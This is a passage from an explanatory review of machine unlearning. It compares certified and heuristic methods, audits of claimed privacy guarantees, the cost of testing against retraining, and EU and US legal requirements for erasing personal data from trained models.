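To reach 40 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the method needed 10 passes, while retraining needed 18. To reach 50 percent, it needed 23, while retraining needed 30. Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, and the relative saving was smaller at the higher target.

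A larger test used a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images. The researchers froze it and applied training and unlearning only to three new layers on top, so the certificate covers the whole network but the noise affects only a small part. The method reached 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10 percent faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60 percent in 32 passes, while retraining took 34.

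An alternative is to train with differential privacy from the start, which requires no further work when someone asks for deletion. But protecting many examples at once takes far more noise than protecting one. In the CIFAR-100 test, models trained this way never exceeded 20 percent accuracy, even with a much weaker guarantee (ε = 50).

### What happens in larger networks

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, ran noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 percent to below 20, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. They prove that, under this type of analysis, the noise in each weight can't fall below a minimum however many steps the method takes, though a different proof might permit less noise. The total noise therefore grows with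 the number of weights, while clipping limits the useful part of each update to the same length however many weights there are.

Their remedy divides the space of weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time while the others stay fixed. This greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also replace the worst-case starting distance, 2C₀, with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models, so the guarantee holds only if that estimate is right.

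Dolgova and Stich also give a more general reason why getting such certificates takes so much computation. The proof for noisy fine-tuning covers any two starting points, including a network with random weights. Suppose the procedure turns the original model into a good one 99 percent of the time, with ε = 1 and a negligible δ. Starting from random weights, it must fail at most e times as often, or about 2.7 percent of the time. The procedure would therefore also train a network from scratch in the same number of steps. So a method with this kind of guarantee can't reliably produce good models much faster than the best retraining procedure.

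This casts doubt on Koloskova and colleagues' suggestion that the savings they report come from the network recovering useful information from its earlier training. In the illustrated run, weight decay halved every weight at each step, so 30 steps shrank the direct contribution of the original weights about a billionfold. By Dolgova and Stich's argument, a random network put through the same steps should do almost as well.

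The argument doesn't apply to proofs that use what is known about a particular model or deletion request. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the example being removed, so removing an ordinary example takes less noise. But for training with noise, it fully certifies unlearning only in ridge regression, a simple linear model, and it names the nonlinear training of deep networks as the main obstacle.

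### Certified and heuristic methods side by side

Zhang and colleagues compared their certified method with heuristic ones after unlearning 1,000 images from a CIFAR-10 network. Retraining lowered accuracy on the forget set from 88.0 to 82.7 percent, while the certified method lowered it only to 87.8. NegGrad+ lowered it to 80.7 and gradient ascent to 79.6, both closer to the retrained model's accuracy. A membership attack was right 78.0 percent of the time against the certified model, 79.4 percent against the fine-tuned one and 79.8 percent against the retrained one, so a lower score did not prove better removal. The certified model took 25 passes to relearn the images and the fine-tuned one took 14, but the retrained model took only 17.

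Van Waerebeke and colleagues make a fairer comparison, on a problem where the guarantee is meaningful. Their method, variance-reduced unlearning (VRU), is certified for losses that are strongly convex, smooth and bounded in slope. Suitably regularized logistic regression meets these conditions, but ordinary deep networks do not.

VRU uses the forget set without the usual risk of overshooting. With s as the share of data to forget, each update follows

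∇ℓ(w; retained example) − ∇ℓ(w_o; retained example) − [s/(1 − s)] · ∇ℓ(w_o; forgotten example)

At the original minimum w_o, the gradients of the retained and forgotten data balance, so the last two terms average zero. They also cancel much of the randomness in the first term. Unlike gradient ascent's, VRU's average update is zero at the retrained solution, so running it longer brings the weights closer to that solution. VRU adds noise once, at the end.

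Van Waerebeke and colleagues compared VRU with SCRUB, NegGrad+ and fine-tuning, using logistic regression on handwritten digits and the same computing budget for each method. VRU had the lowest U-LiRA accuracy for all three forget sets, which were 0.3, 2 and 10 percent of the data. It also fitted the retained data best for the two smaller forget sets. At 10 percent the heuristic methods fitted it better, because VRU's noise grows with the forget set. Most methods kept U-LiRA accuracy close to 50 percent, so there was little leakage to detect. They also measured the distance that the noise must hide instead of deriving it, because the derivation is intractable in most experiments.

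### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate holds only if its assumptions are true and the program matches the proof. If a programmer enters σ² where the code expects σ, noise of 0.1 becomes 0.01. By the formulas above, the ε that the noise can support is then ten times as large, even though the network may look better than before. Proofs can also contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues corrected their error bound after finding that they had misread a result from an earlier paper, though they say the conclusions stand.

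The strength of a guarantee also depends on the reference model. Koloskova and colleagues compare the unlearned model with a retrained one that has gone through the same noisy procedure. Mu and Klabjan call this a weaker form of certification. It still protects privacy, because the reference model is independent of the forget set, but it does not guarantee accuracy.

Even a perfect certificate doesn't guarantee that the model loses a fact that also appears in the retained data, since a model retrained on that data would learn it too. A certificate also doesn't cover everything an outsider can observe. The guarantee in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies only to the released models. Running times, numbers of steps and aborted runs would need a separate analysis, because they might differ depending on whose data the company removed.

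### Auditing a claimed guarantee

An audit can test whether a method lives up to its claimed ε. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, do this as follows:

1. Divide a pool of examples into batches, and choose half of the batches at random.
2. Train a model on the retain set and the chosen batches, then unlearn those batches.
3. Guess from the unlearned model which batches were chosen, using output curves like those of U-LiRA. The auditor may leave out uncertain batches.
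4. Repeat, and convert the average number of correct guesses into a value that ε exceeds with 95 percent confidence.

If unlearning worked perfectly, the model would be the same whichever batches it had unlearned, and about half of the guesses would be right. The conversion assumes δ = 0. The table gives the lower bounds for three methods on a small CIFAR-100 classifier and a model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. In the middle column, the forgotten images come from largely different classes than the retained ones.

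| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |

The Hessian-based method has a certificate for convex losses, but these networks' losses aren't convex, and on random images it did worse than the methods with no certificate. Ye and colleagues also found failures of certified Hessian methods in their audit. The 0.17 for gradient ascent is only a lower bound, so it isn't a certificate.

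These values describe the whole forget set, not one person's risk. Each CIFAR-100 run unlearned about 2,250 images, so an ε of 80 would come to less than 0.04 per image if the leakage were spread evenly, but the audit doesn't show whether it is.

For a version of Koloskova and colleagues' method that clips the weights instead of the gradients, the lower bound was close to zero, as the certificate requires. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe a sharp separation between certified and heuristic methods, but they audited the two groups differently. The heuristic audit on CIFAR-100 used 4,500 batches of one image, while the certified audit used six batches of 750 because small batches had too little effect to detect. Six batches allow only 20 possible choices, and by the paper's formula, 100 runs with every guess correct would give a lower bound of only about 3.2. The certified audit therefore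 could not have produced a bound of 80, though the near-zero result still means that the auditor did little better than guessing.

The lower bound also stayed near zero when the claimed ε was 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice. Either the method removes far more than its proof shows, or the audit misses much of what remains. On simple convex problems, where the researchers could analyze the mechanism directly, the lower bounds came much closer to the claimed values.

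## Should heuristic methods be judged by practical criteria?

The certificates available for deep networks cover only small networks, save little compared with retraining, or allow an ε too large to protect anyone. A developer who wants to avoid retraining a large network therefore has to rely on measurements. Some researchers think measurements are enough if they fit the purpose of the unlearning. Others point out that measurements have often made methods look safer than they were.

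Some researchers have co-written papers on both sides of this question. Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou helped write *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, which argues for practical criteria. They also helped write the 2023 competition report and the paper that warns of a "false sense of privacy".

### The case for practical criteria

Kurmanji and colleagues argued in 2023 that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application. When a person asks for erasure, protecting that person from an attacker comes first, and the developer may accept some loss of accuracy. A developer who deletes out-of-date records to keep a model current cares most about accuracy, and a leftover trace of those records may not matter. Requiring a small ε in both cases would make the second developer lose accuracy or use more computation for protection that nobody needs.

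For some uses, even a perfect certificate that a method matches retraining would not show that it achieves its purpose. Kurmanji and colleagues study one such use, removing bias, where the model should never give the labels attached to the forget set. Suppose annotators labeled 1,000 photographs of female doctors "nurse", and the developer has found half of them. A model retrained without those 500 could still learn the mistake from the other 500, and a method with an ε of zero would then reproduce it. Goel and colleagues saw this happen with planted triggers. Checking the model's answers on new photographs of female doctors would expose the failure.

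The formal definition also covers every property of the weights, including those that no user can observe. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders see only the model's outputs. Certified methods still add noise to hide differences in the weights, even if those differences don't affect any output.

Kurmanji and colleagues also cite the objection that retraining with different settings produces a different distribution of models. A method can then score lower for failing to match one particular kind of retrained model, even if nothing of the forget set remains. This objection is easier to answer, because a tester can choose any useful reference distribution that is independent of the forget set.

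The most pressing argument for practical criteria is that they can be applied now, whereas insisting on a formal guarantee for a large network usually means retraining it or doing nothing. The 2023 competition scored a dozen methods on the same scale. Kurmanji and colleagues found that earlier methods designed around theoretical guarantees often did poorly in practice. They suspect that the guarantees rested on false assumptions, for example that the right weights lie close to the original ones.

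The competition's organizers take a middle position. Their score estimates the ε in the formal definition, but Triantafillou and colleagues accept that other measures may be preferable, or sufficient, for the uses that older methods were designed for. They want researchers to identify the main uses of unlearning and work out how to define and measure success in each.

### The case against relying on tests

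A test can detect only the kinds of leak its designer thought of, which is why U-LiRA found leaks that population tests had missed. Hayes and colleagues want researchers to state, before choosing a test, what an attacker knows and can do, so that others can judge whether the test is strong enough. They expect that companies will probably not adopt heuristic unlearning for privacy without a trustworthy measure.

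Supporters of practical criteria can reply that few real attackers could train hundreds of models, and that a certificate also fails if its assumptions are false. Both points are fair, but they matter less once a company has published a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it when someone invents a better attack. Published weights stay in circulation, so the unlearning has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. A valid certificate would cover those attacks, whereas a test can only cover attacks that already exist.

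Researchers also tune their methods to the test used to rank them, as the competition's entrants did. Hiding the final test helps only if someone independent holds it. A company that assesses its own unlearning can choose the test, the settings and which run to report.

Average accuracy can also miss failures that affect only a few people. Suppose 1,000 people ask for erasure, and a method protects 990 of them perfectly but lets an attacker identify the other ten every time. The attacker's average accuracy is 50.5 percent. With one guess per person, chance alone would typically move that average by about 1.6 points, so the test would probably not detect the failure. Reporting the 95th percentile, as KLoM's developers do, would also miss the ten, because they make up only 1 percent of the group. A certificate with an ε of 0.1 and a δ of zero would limit the attacker's accuracy to 52.5 percent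 for each of the 1,000 people.

Testers could publish results for each person, since per-example tests already produce them. But a precise estimate for one person requires many models, and the worst of 1,000 noisy estimates will look bad even if the method works. Testers would have to repeat the measurement on new models for the people who appear most exposed.

The people who stay in the training data also need protection, because deleting one person's data can expose others. Testers can include retained examples in their tests. A small ε would rule out most of the added risk, because it requires the whole model to resemble a retrained one.

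Finally, *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that users without special access cannot tell whether a company has unlearned their data, and that the company has a reason not to, because stricter unlearning tends to make its model worse. But this objection applies to certified methods too, because a proof shows that a procedure works if a company follows it, and somebody still has to check that the company did.

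### Criteria for three uses

If the criterion depends on the use, a developer needs to choose the criterion before testing. The table lists proposed criteria for three common uses, based on the failures researchers have found so far.

| Use | What must change | Test that fits | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure request | Anything in the model that reveals the person's data or their use in training | A per-example comparison with retrained models, covering retained people too. If the weights are public, also tests of the hidden layers and of relearning | An attacker identifies any one person's data clearly more often than chance, or retained people become easier to identify than after retraining |
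| Corrupted data | The model's behavior on every affected input, including behavior learned from bad examples that nobody has found | Accuracy on new affected inputs, judged by the true labels, and accuracy on ordinary inputs. Both repeated after a little further training | The harm remains or returns, or ordinary accuracy drops too far for the product |
| Memorized text | The model's ability to reproduce the passage | Many sampled answers to the passage's opening words and to reworded questions, repeated after compression and brief further training | The model produces a long stretch of the passage that a model never trained on it would not produce |

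A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, a network may pass a membership test but still respond to a planted trigger. Similarly, a language model may no longer be able to reproduce an article, while U-LiRA can still detect that the article was in its training data. That would not satisfy an erasure request, but it might be acceptable to a publisher who only wants to stop copying.

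In the last row, retaining a fact from the passage does not count as a failure if other documents also contain that fact. It can count as a failure for an erasure request, so the developer has to add every page with the same personal details to the forget set.

A certificate's value also varies between the rows. It is most useful for erasure requests, because the person usually supplies the list of data and any leak can cause harm. For corrupted data, it helps only if the developer has found nearly all the bad examples. For memorized text, it helps only if the forget set includes every copy of the passage, and popular texts have many copies on the web.

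### When does testing pay for itself?

Suppose that unlearning costs 20 percent as much as retraining, roughly the limit in the 2023 competition. Suppose also that the test needs 100 original models, 100 retrained models and 100 unlearning runs, the numbers used for KLoM. If an original model costs as much to train as a retrained one, the cost of the test is

100 + 100 + (100 × 0.2) = 220 retrainings.

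Each later request saves 0.8 of a retraining, so the test pays for itself after 220/0.8 = 275 requests. In general, with N_o original models, N_r retrained models, N_u unlearning runs and an unlearning cost of c retrainings, the number of requests needed is

(N_o + N_r + c · N_u) / (1 − c)

Faster unlearning makes little difference, because training the models for comparison takes most of the compute. If unlearning took only 5 percent of the compute of a retraining, the number of requests the company needs to break even would fall from 275 to 216. Using the competition's version of the test, with one original model and 512 each of the retrained and unlearned models, would raise the number from 275 to 770. Tuning the method by trying 27 combinations of settings, each with 100 unlearning runs on the same 100 original models, would raise it from 275 to 925.

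These figures count only requests that would each have led to a separate retraining. A company that processes requests in monthly batches would need almost 23 years to reach 275, and it would have replaced the model long before then. If it unlearned every day, it would reach 275 in about nine months.

A company that already trains a new model every year can leave the deleted data out of the next run at almost no extra cost. Heuristic unlearning then only has to protect people in the meantime. This works only if the new model doesn't start from the old one's weights or learn from its outputs.

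#### Does the result carry over?

The calculation assumes that a method will work as well on future forget sets as on the tested one. Triantafillou and colleagues want strong evidence of this before anyone spreads the cost over many requests.

The evidence so far gives little reason to rely on heuristic unlearning. The winning method from an unlearning competition did not transfer to FEMNIST with light tuning, and gradient ascent ruined the network for one of the nine forget sets that Georgiev and colleagues tried. Results also vary with how strongly the network memorized the data to be forgotten and how similar that data is to the retained data, and later deletions can disturb earlier ones.

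A test result probably carries over best from one forget set to another when the sets are small, random, similar in size, and removed from the same model. Real deletion requests may not fit this pattern. For example, a news story about a company could lead many people from one town or profession to ask for deletion in the same week, and their data would be more alike than a random sample.

Testing several kinds of forget set would give better evidence. The 100 original models can be reused, but each set needs its own retrained and unlearned models, so testing k sets would take the equivalent of 100 + 120 × k retrainings. Nine sets would take 1,180, which the company would save back after 1,475 requests.

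Testing on a smaller network would take less compute. If the smaller network takes a hundredth as much to train, the test uses as much compute as 2.2 full retrainings, and avoiding retraining makes up for this by the third deletion request. But the result would also have to hold for the large network, and Alon and Dar found that the same methods behave differently as networks get wider.

A valid certificate avoids this problem because its proof covers every forget set that meets its assumptions. A company that expects varied deletion requests benefits more from this coverage than one that expects many similar requests.

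### What the law requires

Laws on erasure don't set a value for ε. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased on six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful use. Organizations can refuse on five other grounds, including freedom of expression and the defense of legal claims.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across countries, investigated how organizations handle erasure requests. In 2025, 32 authorities took part, and 764 organizations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) rates overall compliance as "average". Some organizations had trouble deleting data from backups, and some used ineffective anonymization instead of deletion. Heuristic unlearning carries a similar risk, since it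 also replaces deletion with a process that may leave a person's data recoverable.

#### Models trained on personal data

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in an AI model's weights. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data, namely that somebody extracts personal data from the model itself and that somebody obtains it through queries, intentionally or not. When assessing these risks, authorities should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

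The EDPB's standard is closer to a practical criterion than to a certificate, because it depends on realistic attacks and requires no comparison with a retrained model. But it is stricter than most tests in the unlearning literature. An average over the forget set can't show that the risk is insignificant for every person, and output filters don't stop someone who has the weights from extracting data. The EDPB also states that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks, which is the main argument of the critics of heuristic testing. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one.

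The opinion treats unlearning mainly as an additional safeguard. A company may use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh, and safeguards can help it meet that condition. The EDPB suggests letting people report that a model has memorized or repeated their data, with steps to reproduce the problem, so that the company can try suitable unlearning techniques. The person affected can then check the result by trying the same prompt again, but success would show only that that prompt no longer produces the data.

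If a company used personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine it or order it to erase part of the training data. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. It may consider what the company can do to repair the violation, such as retraining, and whether a measure is technically and financially feasible. The cost of retraining can therefore influence what an authority orders, as can the seriousness of the violation and the risk to people.

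#### Drafts from 2026

Two drafts from July 2026 extend this approach. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover private organizations that collect training data from websites. The possible safeguards they list include measures to limit memorization and repetition of training data, and they recommend deleting or anonymizing personal data as soon as possible. Much of the advice concerns what to collect, which avoids the need for unlearning later.

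The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* were open for comment until October 30, 2026. According to Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'*, the draft allows the same data to be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Under this approach, an unlearned model could be anonymous for a customer who can only query it, but not for a company that has its weights and the original training data.

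Other countries are considering similar rights. Information Age's *Australians to gain 'right to erasure' under privacy reforms* (2026) describes draft laws aimed at social media and search engines.

#### Deleting the whole model

US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had kept the photographs of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs and the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with its users' images. Deleting a model is easier to verify than unlearning and removes any benefit the company gained from the data, but it also destroys everything the model learned from data the company used lawfully.

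Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 Columbia law review article, that the choice of remedy should depend on the seriousness of the harm. They regard unlearning as a partial remedy, to be used alongside collecting less data, differential privacy and strict oversight. For legally significant requests, they recommend exact or certified methods, which leave a record that a company can defend in an audit. They suggest lighter measures, such as output filters, for everyday safety.

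This division fits the evidence on heuristic methods, but it's hard to apply to the largest models because no certified method works for them yet. A company that followed the advice strictly would have to retrain for each significant request or wait for its next model.

Hutson and colleagues also warn that traces of deleted data may remain even when an unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one. If the weights themselves are indistinguishable, they can reveal no more about the deleted data than a retrained model's weights would. The only remaining traces would be information that comes from other people's data and whatever an observer can learn by comparing the new model with the old one. The warning applies more directly to models that match a retrained model only on a limited set of outputs.

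Contracts raise the same problem as laws. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, Houghton (2026) quotes Chris Castle, who runs a research hub on unlearning for musicians. Castle warns musicians that a promise to remove their works from future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them. A musician who also wants the existing model to forget their works would need a contract that names a test for that model and states what happens if it fails.

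### Auditing companies

A legal right to erasure has little effect if companies ignore requests. Lin and colleagues cite Everalbum and the face recognition company Clearview AI as companies that kept personal data after people asked them to delete it. They use game theory to study how an authority should inspect companies that would rather not unlearn.

In their model, a company chooses an ε, and an auditor decides how many tests to run. The auditor can't observe ε directly. If any test fails, the company pays a fine and has to unlearn properly. The company's benefit from its choice is

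u = −Gη²/ε

where η is the share of the training data to delete and G is a constant that depends on the network. The value is negative because it represents the error of the unlearned model. Halving ε doubles this loss, and doubling the share of deleted data quadruples it.

Surprisingly, this means the auditor may do best by inspecting less as deletion requests increase. Suppose a company uses an ε of 1 to delete 1 percent of its data. If requests rise to 2 percent, it has to raise ε to 4 to keep the loss the same. The definition limits any test to 73 percent accuracy at an ε of 1 and 98 percent at an ε of 4. Weaker unlearning may therefore be easier to detect, so the auditor may need fewer tests. Lin and colleagues note that audits in China have fallen while deletion requests have grown, which is consistent with their result but could have many other causes.

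They also find that an auditor does better by announcing in advance how intensively it will inspect. If the commitment is credible, the company can take the risk of a fine into account when it chooses ε. In their simulations, both sides did better than under secret auditing. Announcing the number of inspections is different from publishing the tests, which would let companies tune their models to pass.

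The weakest part of the model is its link between ε and detection. The formal definition limits how well a test can do, but an actual test may do much worse. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a certified method with a claimed ε of 100,000, they detected almost nothing. An auditor who inspected less because violations should be easy to detect could therefore miss most of them. The formula for the company's loss also comes from a proof for strongly convex problems, though Lin and colleagues checked experimentally that the loss falls as ε rises.

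Failing a company after a single bad test also makes false accusations more likely as the number of tests grows. If each test detects a violation 20 percent of the time, ten independent tests will detect it 89 percent of the time. But if each test also wrongly fails an honest company 5 percent of the time, ten tests will fail that company 40 percent of the time. To keep the overall rate of false accusations at 5 percent, the auditor would have to lower the rate for each test to about 0.5 percent, which usually makes violations harder to detect.
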